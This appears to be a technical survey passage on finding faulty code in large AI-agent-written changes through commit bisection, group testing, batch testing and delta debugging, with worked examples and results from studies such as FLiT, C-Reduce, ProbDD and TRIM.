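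If the standard method gives the agent no convincing candidate, the agent runs a binary search through the history of every file the fix changed. At each midpoint, it compares the file at that point with the versions just before and just after the fix to decide whether the bug was already there. When about 30 candidates remain, it reads their changes and picks one. On 200 Linux fixes, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, reached an F1 score of 0.77, against 0.64 for the best earlier method. (F1 combines the share of named commits that are correct with the share of correct commits that are named; 1 is perfect.) On 100 fixes published after the model's training data ended, it scored 0.81.

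But the binary search turned out to be unnecessary. When Risse and Böhme removed it and let the agent choose from all the candidates at once, the score was 0.82 and the cost fell from $0.67 to $0.33 per fix. The agent searched the candidate commits for a short string from the fix, typically about 20 characters long, rather than reading the whole history. For example, one fix replaced a call to a function named fsleep, and a text search for that name found the commit that had added the call.

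This shortcut depends on having the fix. Without the fix's description and changed lines, the binary-search agent's score dropped from 0.81 to 0.48, below the 2005 method's 0.56. An overseer who has only a failing test has no fix to start from, and Risse and Böhme leave open whether an agent could work from a crash report or a failing test instead. For now, their method is better suited to finding which released versions contain a known bug.

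### From the commit to the faulty part

Even a correct bisection identifies only a commit, and a developer still has to find the faulty part within it. In *Using a Sledgehammer to Crack a Nut?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much the commit helps a developer find the faulty file. They used 60 GCC bugs and 60 LLVM bugs whose eventual fixes showed which files were faulty. Their method, BASIC, bisects the compiler's history and lists every source file that the resulting commit changed. They compared it with more elaborate tools, most of which rank files by how much more often failing compilations execute them than passing ones. If a commit changed several files, they assumed that a developer would check the faulty one last, so BASIC's scores are pessimistic.

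| Bugs with a faulty file among the first ... | BASIC, GCC | Best other tool, GCC | BASIC, LLVM | Best other tool, LLVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 file | 21 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| 5 files | 35 | 38 | 34 | 27 |
| 20 files | 35 | 54 | 34 | 47 |

BASIC needed about six builds and an hour and a half per bug. Developers had been using the method for decades, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as the baseline that any new tool should beat. The approaches also complement each other. On GCC, BASIC ranked the faulty file first for 21 bugs, and one coverage-based tool did so for 11 others.

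Checking more than the first five files on BASIC's list located no additional bugs. For 25 of the GCC bugs and 26 of the LLVM bugs, the faulty file was not among the first 20. A likely reason is that a change in one part of a compiler can expose an older fault in another part. Bisection then finds the first version that fails, but the fault was already present in earlier versions that passed, so it isn't in the files that the named commit changed.

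For 14 GCC bugs and 7 LLVM bugs, the developer might have to look through between two and five files. The number is small because compiler developers make small commits. Couder's reason for looking for a commit is that it "(hopefully) contains a very small set of source code changes". Agents may make much larger commits. If they deliver the 1,000 files of the running example in eight commits of 125 files each, bisection finds the right commit in three tests and leaves 125 files to search. If they deliver everything in one commit, all 1,000 files remain to be searched.

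The size of the commits matters much more than their number. Suppose agents raise a team's output 45-fold, as Anthropic's prospectus describes. If this means 45 times as many commits of the old size, a bisection takes five or six more tests. If it means the same number of commits, each 45 times as large, a bisection takes no more tests than before but leaves 45 times as much code to search. Developers can split a large commit afterwards, but this creates intermediate versions that nobody has ever built, and many of them may not compile.

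## Group testing: finding several independent faults

When agents deliver 1,000 new files in a single commit, bisecting the history cannot narrow down which files are faulty, and there may be several. If each faulty file breaks the system by itself, the overseer can use *group testing*, which finds the few bad items in a large collection by testing many of them together. Army doctors faced the same problem when they screened soldiers for syphilis. Standard group testing methods assume that a test fails exactly when the group contains at least one bad item. For code, this requires that the faults be independent and that any file can be replaced with a reference version.

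### Groups of eleven

In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed that the army test pooled blood samples for syphilis. If a pool tests negative, the doctors clear the whole group, and if it tests positive, they test each member separately. The software equivalent of a pool is a hybrid with, say, 11 suspect files and 989 trusted ones.

Suppose each file has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Groups of 11 require 91 hybrids. Each hybrid passes with probability 0.99^11, or about 90 percent, so nine or ten fail, and testing their files one by one takes about 105 more tests. The total is about 196 tests, or 0.2 per file. For groups of N files, each healthy with probability q, the expected number of tests per file is

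1/N + 1 − q^N,

a formula found in *On a Couple of Unresolved Group Testing Conjectures* (2021). The 1/N is the cost of the group tests, and the rest is the cost of testing individual files from groups that fail. At a 1 percent fault rate, eleven is the best group size. Groups of five cost 0.25 tests per file and groups of 30 cost 0.29.

Dorfman's method takes only two rounds, and all the tests in a round can run at the same time. The overseer also chooses the groups, so files that only build together can go in the same group. Aldridge and colleagues report that it was the most widely used form of group testing during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the University of Cambridge pooled samples from students who lived together.

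Dorfman's scheme uses more tests than necessary. At a 1 percent fault rate, it needs about 196 tests per 1,000 files, while the counting bound is about 81. A group of 11 files fails only about a tenth of the time, so each group test yields only about half a bit of information. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (2025) calls the scheme "highly suboptimal" when faults are rare enough.

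### Splitting the groups that fail

*Binary splitting* searches a failed group more efficiently. The overseer tests half of the group's files. If that half fails, the search continues inside it. If it passes, the other half must contain a fault, so the overseer can split that half without testing it first. After isolating one faulty file, the overseer replaces it with its trusted version, checks whether the rest still fails, and if so starts again. The overseer doesn't have to repair the faulty file before the next search, as it would when bisecting a commit history.

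With five faults, this takes at most 55 tests, with ten to find each fault and one after each find to check whether any remain. The overseer doesn't need to know in advance that there are five. However, the early tests in each search are mostly wasted, because a hybrid in which half the files are suspect almost always fails while several faults remain.

Frank Hwang's *generalized binary splitting* avoids this by starting with smaller groups. Aldridge (2019), in *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, analyses a version with groups of m files, where m is a power of two. If a group passes, one test has cleared m files. If it fails, log₂ m further tests find one faulty file, and any files whose status is still unknown go back to the pile. With k faults among n files, the worst case is about

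T = (n − k)/m + k(1 + log₂ m).

For five faults among 1,000 files, the best choice is m = 128, which gives at most 48 tests against a counting bound of 43. For 20 faults, m = 32 gives 151 tests against a bound of 138. Aldridge proves that for large n and any fault rate up to one half, the number of tests is within about 11 percent of the bound in the worst case and 5 percent on average. When faults are rare, the number grows as k log₂(n/k), so doubling the number of files adds about one test per fault.

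Choosing m requires a rough estimate of k, which the overseer may not have. Aldridge and colleagues note that some procedures estimate k using a number of tests proportional to log n. Other algorithms need no estimate. According to *Upper and Lower Bounds for Competitive Group Testing* (2020), Du and Hwang published in 1993 the first of these with a guaranteed limit on the number of tests. It needs at most 2.75 times as many tests as the best algorithm that is given k, plus a fixed number of extra tests.

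### Running all the tests at once

If each test takes an hour, 48 tests in sequence take two days. An overseer with plenty of machines may prefer to run more tests, all at the same time, and get the answer in an hour. This requires a non-adaptive design, which fixes the contents of every hybrid before any results come in.

A *test matrix* describes such a design. It has a row for each test and a column for each file, with a 1 where the test includes the suspect version of that file and a 0 elsewhere. Here is a design for 12 files, A to L, of which at most two are faulty. The overseer would see these results if D and H were faulty.

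| Test | Suspect files in the hybrid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, G, K | fail |
| 2 | A, E, H, L | fail |
| 3 | A, F, I, J | pass |
| 4 | B, D, I, L | fail |
| 5 | B, E, G, J | pass |
| 6 | B, F, H, K | fail |
| 7 | C, D, H, J | fail |
| 8 | C, E, I, K | pass |
| 9 | C, F, G, L | pass |

The simplest decoder, called COMP in the group-testing literature, marks every file that appears in a passing test as good and the rest as faulty. Here the four passing tests include ten of the files, so COMP marks the other two, D and H, as faulty.

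This works for any two faulty files. Each file is in three tests, and any two files share at most one test, so two faulty files can cause at most two of a healthy file's tests to fail. At least one of its tests passes, which clears it. A matrix is *k-disjunct* if, for any k files and any other file, some test includes the other file and none of the k. With such a matrix, COMP is always right when at most k files are faulty.

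Larger designs save more tests. Aldridge and colleagues mention a construction by Kautz and Singleton based on error-correcting codes. A version that handles up to five faults gives each file a different quadratic polynomial modulo 11, of which there are 1,331. Each input from 0 to 10 has 11 tests, one for each possible output, and a file goes in the test that matches its polynomial's output. The design therefore covers up to 1,331 files with 121 tests, and each file is in 11 of them. Two different quadratics agree on at most two inputs, so five faulty files can make at most ten of a healthy file's 11 tests fail, and at least one still passes.

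Guaranteeing a correct result takes many more tests as the number of faults grows. For up to 20 faults, a version of the same construction takes 672 tests. A disjunct matrix must identify every possible set of k faulty files, so for large n it needs at least on the order of k² log n / log k tests. Known designs use on the order of k² log n, while adaptive splitting needs only about k log n.

In October 2026, mathematicians settled a related 1985 question about how many tests a zero-error design needs before it can handle more files than it has tests. Bassalygo gave an early lower bound of (k+1)(k+2)/2. Huang and Liu (2026), in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, raised this to k² + k + 2. Later that month Hu and Zhang (2026), in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, proved that the minimum is at least (k+1)², with equality when k+1 is a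 power of a prime. For k = 2, no design with fewer than nine tests beats testing the files one by one, so the 12-file design above is the smallest of its kind.

If there are more files than tests, the columns of the matrix are linearly dependent. The proof uses this to find two separate sets of files that can be given positive weights so that both sets have the same total weight in every test. Every test that includes a file from one set must then also include a file from the other. Because the matrix is disjunct, covering all of a file's tests takes at least k + 1 files from the other set, and adding up this requirement over the files gives the bound.

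For 1,000 files, the result means that if there may be 31 or more faults, no fixed plan that guarantees the right answer can use fewer tests than testing each file individually, because (31 + 1)² is 1,024, which is more than 1,000. Bassalygo's bound shows this only for 44 or more faults.

### Accepting a small risk, or a second round

Allowing a small chance of error brings the number of tests needed back to the order of k log n. Suppose five of 1,000 files are faulty, and each file goes into 17 tests chosen at random from 120. About half the tests fail. A healthy file remains a suspect only if all 17 of its tests fail, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 2^17, or 1 in 131,000. The chance that any of the 995 healthy files remains a suspect is about 1 percent. With four times as many faults, 17 tests per file give about the same risk if the total number of tests also grows fourfold, to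 480.

With five faults, accepting a risk of error saves almost no tests, because the polynomial design identifies the faults with certainty in 121 tests. With 20 faults, accepting that risk saves almost 200 tests. COMP may label a healthy file as faulty, but it never labels a faulty file as healthy.

Better decoders also use the failing tests. If COMP has cleared all but one file in a failing test, the remaining file must be faulty. Aldridge and colleagues report that, with good decoding, a non-adaptive design can approach the counting bound as n grows while its error probability shrinks towards zero, provided k grows no faster than about n^0.409.

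A second round removes the risk and also saves tests. With five faults, the overseer could run 50 tests in parallel, with each file in seven of them. This leaves the five faulty files and, on average, about eight healthy ones as suspects. Testing those 13 files separately shows which are faulty, for a total of about 63 tests.

| Method for 1,000 files | Rounds | Tests, 5 faults | Tests, 20 faults |
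|---|---|---|---|
| Each file alone | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Polynomial design, no risk of error | 1 | 121 | 672 |
| Random design, about 1 percent risk | 1 | 120 | 480 |
| Dorfman with the best group size | 2 | up to 142 | up to 283 |
| Random design, then single files | 2 | about 63 | about 195 |
| Generalized binary splitting | one test at a time | up to 48 | up to 151 |
| Counting bound | | 43 | 138 |

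These figures assume that every hybrid builds, an assumption that is a bigger problem for random designs than for Dorfman's groups. In the earlier example, where the two files in each of ten pairs must come from the same version, only about 6 percent of the hybrids in the 120-test random design would build, unless the overseer treated each pair as a single part.

### When faults are too common

Group testing saves tests only while most groups have a fair chance of passing. Suppose the overseer tests files in pairs and, when a pair fails, tests the first file alone. If each file is healthy with probability q, this takes 2 − q² tests on average. It always shows whether the first file is faulty, and it shows whether the second is faulty whenever the first is healthy, so it classifies 1 + q files on average. Testing files individually takes one test per file, so pairs need fewer tests when 2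 − q² < 1 + q. This holds when q is above 0.618, meaning that fewer than 38.2 percent of files are faulty.

Peter Ungar proved in 1960 that no other scheme does better above this rate either. If the overseer wants to minimize the number of tests in the worst case instead of on average, testing files in pairs helps as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty. Riccio and Colbourn proved that nothing helps above 36.9 percent, but whether any other scheme helps between a third and 36.9 percent is an open question.

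The limit for non-adaptive designs is much stricter. If a fixed share of the files is faulty, however small, no such design can beat one-by-one testing once n is large enough. *Individual testing is optimal for nonadaptive group testing in the linear regime* (2018) extends this result to designs that allow a small probability of error. The number of tests grows as k log n, which eventually exceeds n if k is a fixed share of n, but n may have to be very large before that happens. With ten faults among 1,000 files, a random design still needs only about 240 tests for a 1 percent risk of error.

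In practice, some files are more likely to be faulty than others. *Conjectures on Optimal Nested Generalized Group Testing Algorithm* (2018) quotes a theorem by Yao and Hwang that if an optimal procedure tests some file alone, then there is an optimal procedure that also tests alone every file more likely to be faulty. So it makes sense to test the files most likely to be faulty separately and group the others.

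### FLiT's search, test by test

FLiT, the tool that traces changed numerical results to the compiled files responsible, uses binary splitting with some extra checks. Bentley and colleagues illustrate the method with ten items, where items 2, 8 and 9 are faulty.

| Test | Suspect items | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | fail | There is a fault |
| 2 | 1–5 | fail | It has a fault; split it |
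| 3 | 1, 2 | fail | Split again |
| 4 | 1 | pass | 2 must be faulty |
| 5 | 2 | fail | 2 confirmed |
| 6 | 3–10 | fail | Another fault remains |
| 7 | 3–6 | pass | The fault is in 7–10 |
| 8 | 7, 8 | fail | Split again |
| 9 | 7 | pass | 8 must be faulty |
| 10 | 8 | fail | 8 confirmed |
| 11 | 9, 10 | fail | Another fault remains |
| 12 | 9 | fail | 9 is faulty |
| 13 | 10 | pass | No faults remain |

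Ordinary binary splitting would skip tests 5 and 10, because it has already found items 2 and 8 by elimination. FLiT runs them to check its assumption that each faulty item causes a failure by itself. Suppose items 3 and 7 caused a failure only when tested together. Items 1–5 would pass, so the search would move to 6–10, keep getting passes and end at item 10. Testing item 10 alone would give another pass, and FLiT would stop with an error instead of reporting item 10 as faulty.

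FLiT's test returns the size of the deviation from the trusted result, so its final check can compare the deviation for items 2, 8 and 9 together to the deviation for all ten. Bentley and colleagues assume that different sets of faulty items produce different deviations, so if the two match, the three items explain the whole problem.

With a test that returns only pass or fail, this check would not show whether the search had missed a fourth faulty item, because items 2, 8 and 9 would fail together either way. The overseer should instead test the opposite hybrid, with trusted versions of 2, 8 and 9 and suspect versions of the other seven. If it passes, the search has found every independent fault.

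FLiT searches first for the faulty files and then for the faulty functions inside them. To mix functions within a file, it makes two compiled copies of the file and marks different functions in each as "weak". When the linker, the program that joins compiled files, finds a weak and an ordinary version of the same function, it keeps the ordinary one. This mixing requires a compiler setting that stops functions from being merged into code in other files. If the changed results disappear under that setting, FLiT can report the faulty file but not the functions.

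Bentley and colleagues tried this on MFEM, a scientific library with 97 source files and 2,998 functions. They ran its 19 example programs under 244 combinations of compiler and settings, and 1,086 of the runs gave results that differed from the trusted ones. FLiT searched for the cause of each difference, using an average of 30 runs per search. It found nine responsible functions in one case and one in another, where the error was over 180 percent.

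But it completed the file search in only 880 of the 1,086 cases and the function search in 660 of those 880, so it named functions in 61 percent of cases overall. In the rest, the hybrid crashed. All 206 failures in the file search involved Intel's compiler, whose files sometimes crashed when linked with files from GCC, even though Intel claims that the two are compatible.

FLiT made no mistakes on the 4,376 planted perturbations. It identified the exact function in 2,690 cases. In another 984, the function wasn't visible to the linker, often because the compiler had merged it into another. FLiT then identified the closest visible function that called it. The remaining 702 didn't change the output. However, each run had only one planted fault, so the experiment didn't test how well FLiT separates several faults.

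Finding several faults can take many more runs than finding one. In the gas simulation Laghos, FLiT found the main culprit in 14 runs when it compared only the first few digits of the results. When it compared every digit, it took 57 to 69 runs and found up to seven functions that contributed to the difference.

### Batches of commits

Software companies use group testing on new commits and call it *batch testing*. They test several commits together, and if the batch fails, they look for the culprits. *Bisecting Commits and Modeling Commit Risk during Testing* (Najafi, Rigby and Shang, 2019) simulated this with nine months of data from three projects at the telecommunications company Ericsson. Commits in a batch at Ericsson are supposed to be independent and have no fixed order, so the company can test any subset. It halves a failing batch and tests both halves, which takes 2 log₂ n + 1 runs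 to find one culprit among n commits. Binary splitting would save some of these runs, because when the first half passes, the second half must fail.

The table compares the largest savings in the simulation with the most that the counting bound allows, assuming that culprits are scattered at random.

| Project | Commits that are culprits | Runs saved | Most that could be saved | Runs saved with flaky tests |
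|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8% | 50% | 64% | 7% |
| B | 8.6% | 47% | 58% | 14% |
| C | 2.8% | 74% | 82% | 41% |

Without flaky tests, this simple method achieves most of the possible savings. Project C saved 72 percent with batches of nine, and larger batches added little. Flaky tests reduce the savings because each false alarm starts a search for a fault that doesn't exist, and larger batches are more likely to trigger a false alarm. With flaky tests, the best batch size fell to four in projects B and C and two in project A.

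One argument for small batches is that testing each commit separately after a failure takes no more runs than halving. Halving a failed batch of four takes five runs by Ericsson's method, counting the first run of the whole batch. Testing the four commits separately also brings the total to five, and those four tests can run at the same time. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) uses a rule, BatchStop4, that halves a failing batch until four commits are left and then tests each of them. In its example, eight changes require 24 test runs between them. Batching removes the duplicates, leaving six, and finding the culprit takes six more, for a total of 12.

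Batching also helps open-source projects. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski, 2026) cites earlier work by Beheshtian and colleagues in which simple batches saved 44 to 50 percent of test runs and shortened the wait for results by up to 37 percent.

Companies can also test risky commits separately, as Yao and Hwang's theorem suggests. Najafi and colleagues ranked the commits in each failed batch of four by how often changes to the same files had broken the same tests before. Testing each of the top two alone and the other two together used 9.0 percent fewer runs than halving in project B and 7.6 percent fewer in project C. The top two included 63 to 66 percent of the culprits, a modest improvement on the 50 percent that picking two at random would have included on average.

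Sayedsalehi and colleagues applied the idea to changes that slow down the Firefox browser. They trained language models to estimate each commit's risk from its description and code, then tested risky commits sooner and in smaller batches. In a simulation on past commits, their best method used 32.4 percent fewer test runs than a baseline modelled on Mozilla's process. The longest time to find a culprit fell by 26.2 percent, while the average stayed about the same. They estimate Mozilla would save $491,000 a year. Their most accurate risk model ranked a harmful commit above a harmless one about 69 percent of the time, but that figure is uncertain because the test data contained only 15 harmful commits.

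A ranking can also narrow the search without any further end-to-end tests. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) describes Fonte, a tool that estimates which code is likely to be faulty and then ranks the commits that changed it. The researchers applied it to 23 failed batches of commits from the database SAP HANA, averaging 18 commits each. The culprit ranked first in 43 percent of the batches and among the top five in 87 percent. An overseer could test the top five commits separately and split the rest only if all five pass.

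## Delta debugging: shrinking a failing set

Group testing finds faults that each break the system by themselves, but it misses pairs that fail only together, such as files 12 and 417 in the empty-list example. *Delta debugging* can find such a pair. It starts with a failing set of suspect parts and removes parts while the set still fails, until every remaining part is needed for the failure.

The two methods also give different answers when faults are independent. If files 12, 417 and 803 each break the system, group testing finds all three, but delta debugging finds only one, because a hybrid with one broken file still fails. The overseer then has to repair that file and search again.

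Zeller (1999) introduced delta debugging in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, and Cox later found an error in that version of the method. Its best-known form is *ddmin*, short for minimizing delta debugging, which Cleve and Zeller (2000) describe in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*.

### ddmin on eight parts

At every stage, ddmin has a set of suspect parts that is known to fail, divided into groups of about equal size. It starts with all the parts, split into two groups.

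1. Test each group by itself, with trusted versions of everything else. If a group fails, it becomes the current set. Divide it in two and start again.
2. If no group fails, leave out one group at a time and test the rest of the current set. If the rest fails, it becomes the current set, with one group fewer (but at least two). Go back to step 1.
3. If that doesn't help either, double the number of groups and go back to step 1.
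4. Stop when every group is a single part and no test in steps 1 and 2 fails.

Suppose part 6 of eight is faulty. To find it, ddmin runs five tests: parts 1–4 pass, parts 5–8 fail, parts 5 and 6 fail, part 5 passes, and part 6 fails. Bisection would need only three, but when one half passes, ddmin still has to test the other, since the failure may depend on parts from both.

Now suppose that the failure needs parts 3 and 6 together.

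| Test | Suspect parts in the hybrid | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | pass | Try the other half |
| 2 | 5–8 | pass | Divide into four groups |
| 3–6 | 1–2, then 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 | all pass | Leave out one group at a time |
| 7 | 3–8 | fail | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | pass | Put 5 and 6 back |
| 9 | 3–6 | fail | Drop 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3, then 4, 5 and 6 | all pass | Leave out one part at a time |
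| 14 | 4–6 | pass | Put 3 back |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | fail | Drop 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | fail | Drop 5 |

Parts 3 and 6 have each already passed alone, so the search ends after 16 tests. The search needs step 2 because parts 3 and 6 are never in the same small group, but leaving out a group that contains neither of them preserves the failure. The count leaves out 18 repeats of earlier tests, which the overseer can skip by storing every result.

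### What the answer guarantees

The set ddmin returns is *1-minimal*, meaning that leaving out any single part makes the failure disappear or leaves the test unresolved. A smaller failing set may still exist. Suppose parts 3 and 6 cause the failure as before, and the healthy parts 5 and 7 changed their shared interface together, so a hybrid with only one of them doesn't build. ddmin ends with parts 3, 5, 6 and 7. Leaving out part 3 or 6 removes the failure, leaving out part 5 or 7 breaks the build, and ddmin never tries leaving out 5 and 7 together. Ruling out a smaller failing set would require testing every combination.

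A failing set can also contain more than one minimal failing set. If parts 1 and 2 fail together and part 8 fails alone, ddmin returns parts 1 and 2 because it tests the first half first.

In the best case, the first group tested fails every time, and ddmin needs only log₂ n tests for n parts. Finding a single faulty file among 1,000 takes at most about 20 tests. In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n tests, or about a million for 1,000 files. It uses about 4n of these to split the set from two groups down to single parts without removing anything. If the only removal that works after that is always the last one tried, removing one part out of k takes up to 2k tests, and these rounds add up to n² − n. Storing results saves roughly half of the tests, since each part needs testing alone only once.

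### When larger sets always fail

If the failure is monotone, meaning that adding suspect parts never makes it disappear, the overseer can skip any subset of a set that has already passed. In the example with parts 3 and 6, this removes tests 3–6 and 10–13, cutting the total from 16 to eight. According to Cleve and Zeller, the worst-case number of tests then grows in proportion to n instead of n², but only if every test gives a usable answer. If a hybrid doesn't build, the overseer can't conclude anything about smaller ones, because removing another part may repair the build. Monotonicity also strengthens the guarantee, because a 1-minimal set is then truly minimal.

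Other fields have the same problem. In 2004 Ulrich Junker published QuickXplain, an algorithm that explains why a set of requirements, such as the options a customer has chosen for a product, can't all be met by looking for a minimal subset that still conflicts. Computer scientists call the general task finding a *minimal set over a monotone predicate*. A monotone predicate is a yes-or-no property that a set keeps when elements are added.

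QuickXplain leaves half of the parts in place while it shrinks the other half, and then does the reverse. With parts 1–4 in place, it finds that the failure needs only part 6 from the second half. With part 6 in place, it finds that the failure needs only part 3 from the first. This takes eight tests, the same as ddmin with the shortcut, but QuickXplain copes better with larger numbers. To find a minimal set of k parts among n, it needs at most about

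2k log₂(n/k) + 2k

tests, or about 40 for an interacting pair among 1,000 files. If the failure isn't monotone, QuickXplain still returns a set that fails, but the set may include parts that the failure doesn't need. ddmin's result is 1-minimal either way.

### Isolating a difference

The overseer may not need the whole failing set. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, distinguish simplifying a failing case from isolating the difference between a failing case and a passing one. To isolate the difference, the overseer starts with a passing set and a larger failing set, then narrows the gap by growing the passing set and shrinking the failing one.

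In the example with parts 3 and 6, the passing set starts empty and the failing set starts with all eight parts. Parts 1–4 pass, so they become the new passing set. Parts 1–6 fail, so they become the new failing set. Parts 1–5 pass, so the two sets now differ only in part 6. This took three tests instead of 16.

The overseer learns only that adding part 6 to parts 1–5 causes the failure, not that part 6 interacts with part 3. But the search also produces two nearly identical hybrids, one working and one broken, and a developer can compare how they run.

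### 178,000 changed lines in GDB

Zeller's first case study was the debugger GDB. Version 4.16 worked for him but version 4.17 did not, and 178,000 lines had changed between them. Because he had no sequence of small commits to bisect, he divided the difference into 8,721 textual changes, separated by at least two unchanged lines, and searched them with an early variant of ddmin.

Delta debugging took 470 tests to find the one responsible change among 8,721, or about 25 hours at an average of 190 seconds per test. Bisection would have needed only 14 tests if every hybrid had built. Cleve and Zeller report that nearly all the tests were unresolved, because an arbitrary selection of the changes rarely made a consistent program. The search could make progress only once it was adding very few changes to the old version or leaving very few out of the new one.

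Grouping related changes made the search much faster. It took 289 tests when changes in the same file or directory were kept together, and 97 tests and about four hours when changes to the same function were also kept together. Changes to the same function often depend on each other, so applying them together produces fewer broken builds.

Knowing the order of the changes helps even more. If each change depends on all the earlier ones, the only consistent hybrids are the versions in the history, and ddmin becomes a bisection. When agents deliver their work as one large commit, the overseer can recover some of the order from the agents' session logs.

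### Reducers that understand the program

Developers more often use ddmin to shrink the input that makes a program fail. Each part is then a piece of the input, and leaving it out means deleting it. Cleve and Zeller describe a crash in the Mozilla browser that followed 95 user actions on a web page of 896 lines. Their prototype reduced the actions to three in 39 tests and the page to a single line in another 57.

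Deleting pieces works less well when the input is a program. To remove a parameter from a function, for example, a reducer has to change the function and every call to it together. If it deletes text in only one place, the program no longer compiles, so the parameter stays. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) addresses this with a tool called C-Reduce, which tries more than 50 kinds of change to a C program that triggers a compiler bug and repeats them until none helps. Some changes delete lines, as ddmin does. Others remove a parameter together with its uses, or replace a call with the body of the function, which can make the program longer at first but lets C-Reduce delete more later.

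Regehr and colleagues compared C-Reduce with a widely used line-based form of delta debugging on 98 compiler bugs.

| Average program size in bytes | 41 bugs that produce wrong code | 57 bugs that crash the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58,208 | 108,608 |
| After line-based delta debugging | 7,256 | 10,407 |
| After C-Reduce | 258 | 151 |

C-Reduce's extra work took little time. Its median running time on the wrong-code bugs was seven minutes, compared with four for the line-based tool.

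A reducer can also lose the original bug while every test seems to succeed. Suppose a program sets x to 2 and returns x + 1, and a faulty compiler makes it return the wrong value. If the reducer deletes the line that sets x, two compilers may still produce different results, but only because the C standard doesn't specify the value of an unset variable. The remaining program doesn't show a compiler bug. When Regehr and colleagues relied on ordinary warnings and checking tools to catch such cases, 12 of the 41 wrong-code reductions ended with an invalid program. They needed two much stricter tools to prevent this.

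The reduction can also drift from one real bug to another. For crashes, C-Reduce avoids this by requiring the same error message every time. Wrong output comes with no message that identifies the bug, so Regehr and colleagues suggest fixing whatever bug the small program triggers and then running the original again. An overseer can use both methods when shrinking a set of suspect files.

A reducer can even use some knowledge of the program to decide how to divide the parts. ddmin makes groups with equal numbers of parts, although one part may be far larger than another and so more likely to be needed for the failure. *WDD*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), describes a version that makes groups of equal total size instead. They tested it on 62 inputs in two reducers that work on a program's syntax tree, and it cut running time by 51 percent in HDD but only 7 percent in Perses.

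### Skipping tests that rarely help

Another way to speed up ddmin is to leave out tests that seldom lead anywhere. *Probabilistic delta debugging*, or ProbDD, assigns every part the same initial probability p of being necessary for the failure. If it removes s parts at once, the failure survives with probability (1 − p)^s, so the expected number of parts removed is

s(1 − p)^s.

ProbDD chooses the s that makes this largest. If the failure disappears, ProbDD restores the parts and raises their probabilities, so later removals are smaller.

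Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, found that ProbDD used 52 percent fewer tests than ddmin on 76 benchmarks and took 27 percent less time. But its probabilities contributed little to the improvement. They grow by a factor of about 1.58 each round for all the parts that remain, so they depend only on the number of rounds. Starting from a probability of 0.1, ProbDD removes about ten parts at a time, then six, three, two and one. A simplified version that follows such a schedule without tracking probabilities did just as well.

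ProbDD's savings come from skipping two kinds of test that ddmin runs. On 20 C programs, ddmin ran 901,128 tests. In 54 percent of them, it kept one small group and removed everything else, which worked nine times. In another 19 percent, it retried removing a group it had failed to remove before, which worked 222 times.

Those retries also make ddmin's result 1-minimal, because removing one part can make another removable. ProbDD, which doesn't retry parts this way, left at least one removable part in 76 of 6,871 searches. Rerunning ProbDD until its result stops changing makes this less common.

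The results may not carry over fully to hybrids. A small fragment of a program seldom compiles, but a hybrid places a small group of suspect files in a complete reference version, so testing the group alone should work more often. ProbDD's initial probability also has to suit the problem. With p = 0.1 and 1,000 files, its first round would take about 100 tests, several times what ddmin needs to find a single faulty file.

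Tao and Xue (2025) take another approach in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*. Skipping every set that lies inside a passing one is safe only if the failure is monotone, which nobody knows beforehand. Their method estimates it during the search. It keeps a score M, starting at 0. Whenever a new set fails, the score rises by one if every larger set containing it that the search has tried also failed, and drops by one if any of them passed. When the next planned test lies inside a set that has passed, the method skips it with probability

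1/(1 + e^(−M)).

This is 50 percent at the start and 98 percent after four results that fit monotonicity.

On 30 C programs, the method ran 80.5 percent fewer tests on average than Chisel, a reducer built on ddmin. On the programs both finished within three hours, it took 59 percent less time. It was 22 percent faster than ProbDD, even though it ran 13 percent more tests, because it spent less time choosing each one.

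Skipping tests made the final versions of three programs larger than Chisel's, by up to 2.7 percent. Tao and Xue examined one of these programs, where the method had skipped four tests that would have reproduced the bug. In one case, the larger program hadn't compiled because it used an undefined label, and the method had counted this as a pass. In the other three, the failure really wasn't monotone, because removing some "if" statements let the compiler optimize more aggressively, which exposed the bug.

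### Trimming patches written by agents

The same kind of search can shrink a patch that works. It removes a change only if the tests still pass without it, so whatever it removes was unnecessary. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (July 2026) do this in *TRIM*. They noticed that agents edit code, run the tests and edit again until the tests pass, but seldom remove the edits that turned out not to help. In one repair of a memory leak in Linux, an agent changed 21 lines in three rounds of editing, and only three of those lines were necessary.

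Their tool, TRIM, uses the record of the agent's work to decide which edits to remove together. It first tries to remove everything the agent changed between one test run and the next, starting with the latest round, then all the remaining edits to each file, and finally single edits. TRIM keeps a removal if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. Going through each level once takes a number of tests proportional to the number of edits. TRIM can also repeat each level until it can remove nothing more. This makes the result 1-minimal, but in the worst case the number of tests grows with the square of the number of edits. In practice, both settings produced the same patch 96.4 percent of the time.

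Mathai and colleagues tested TRIM on patches that four agents wrote for Linux kernel bugs. It removed between 17.9 and 32.9 percent of the changed lines, depending on the agent. For the agent with the most surplus code, they also ran delta debugging on the final patch, without the record of how the agent wrote it.

| Method | Changed lines removed | Kernel tests in total | Most tests for one bug |
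|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 32.9% | about 2,600 | 16 |
| Delta debugging on the patch | 31.5% | about 5,200 | 43 |

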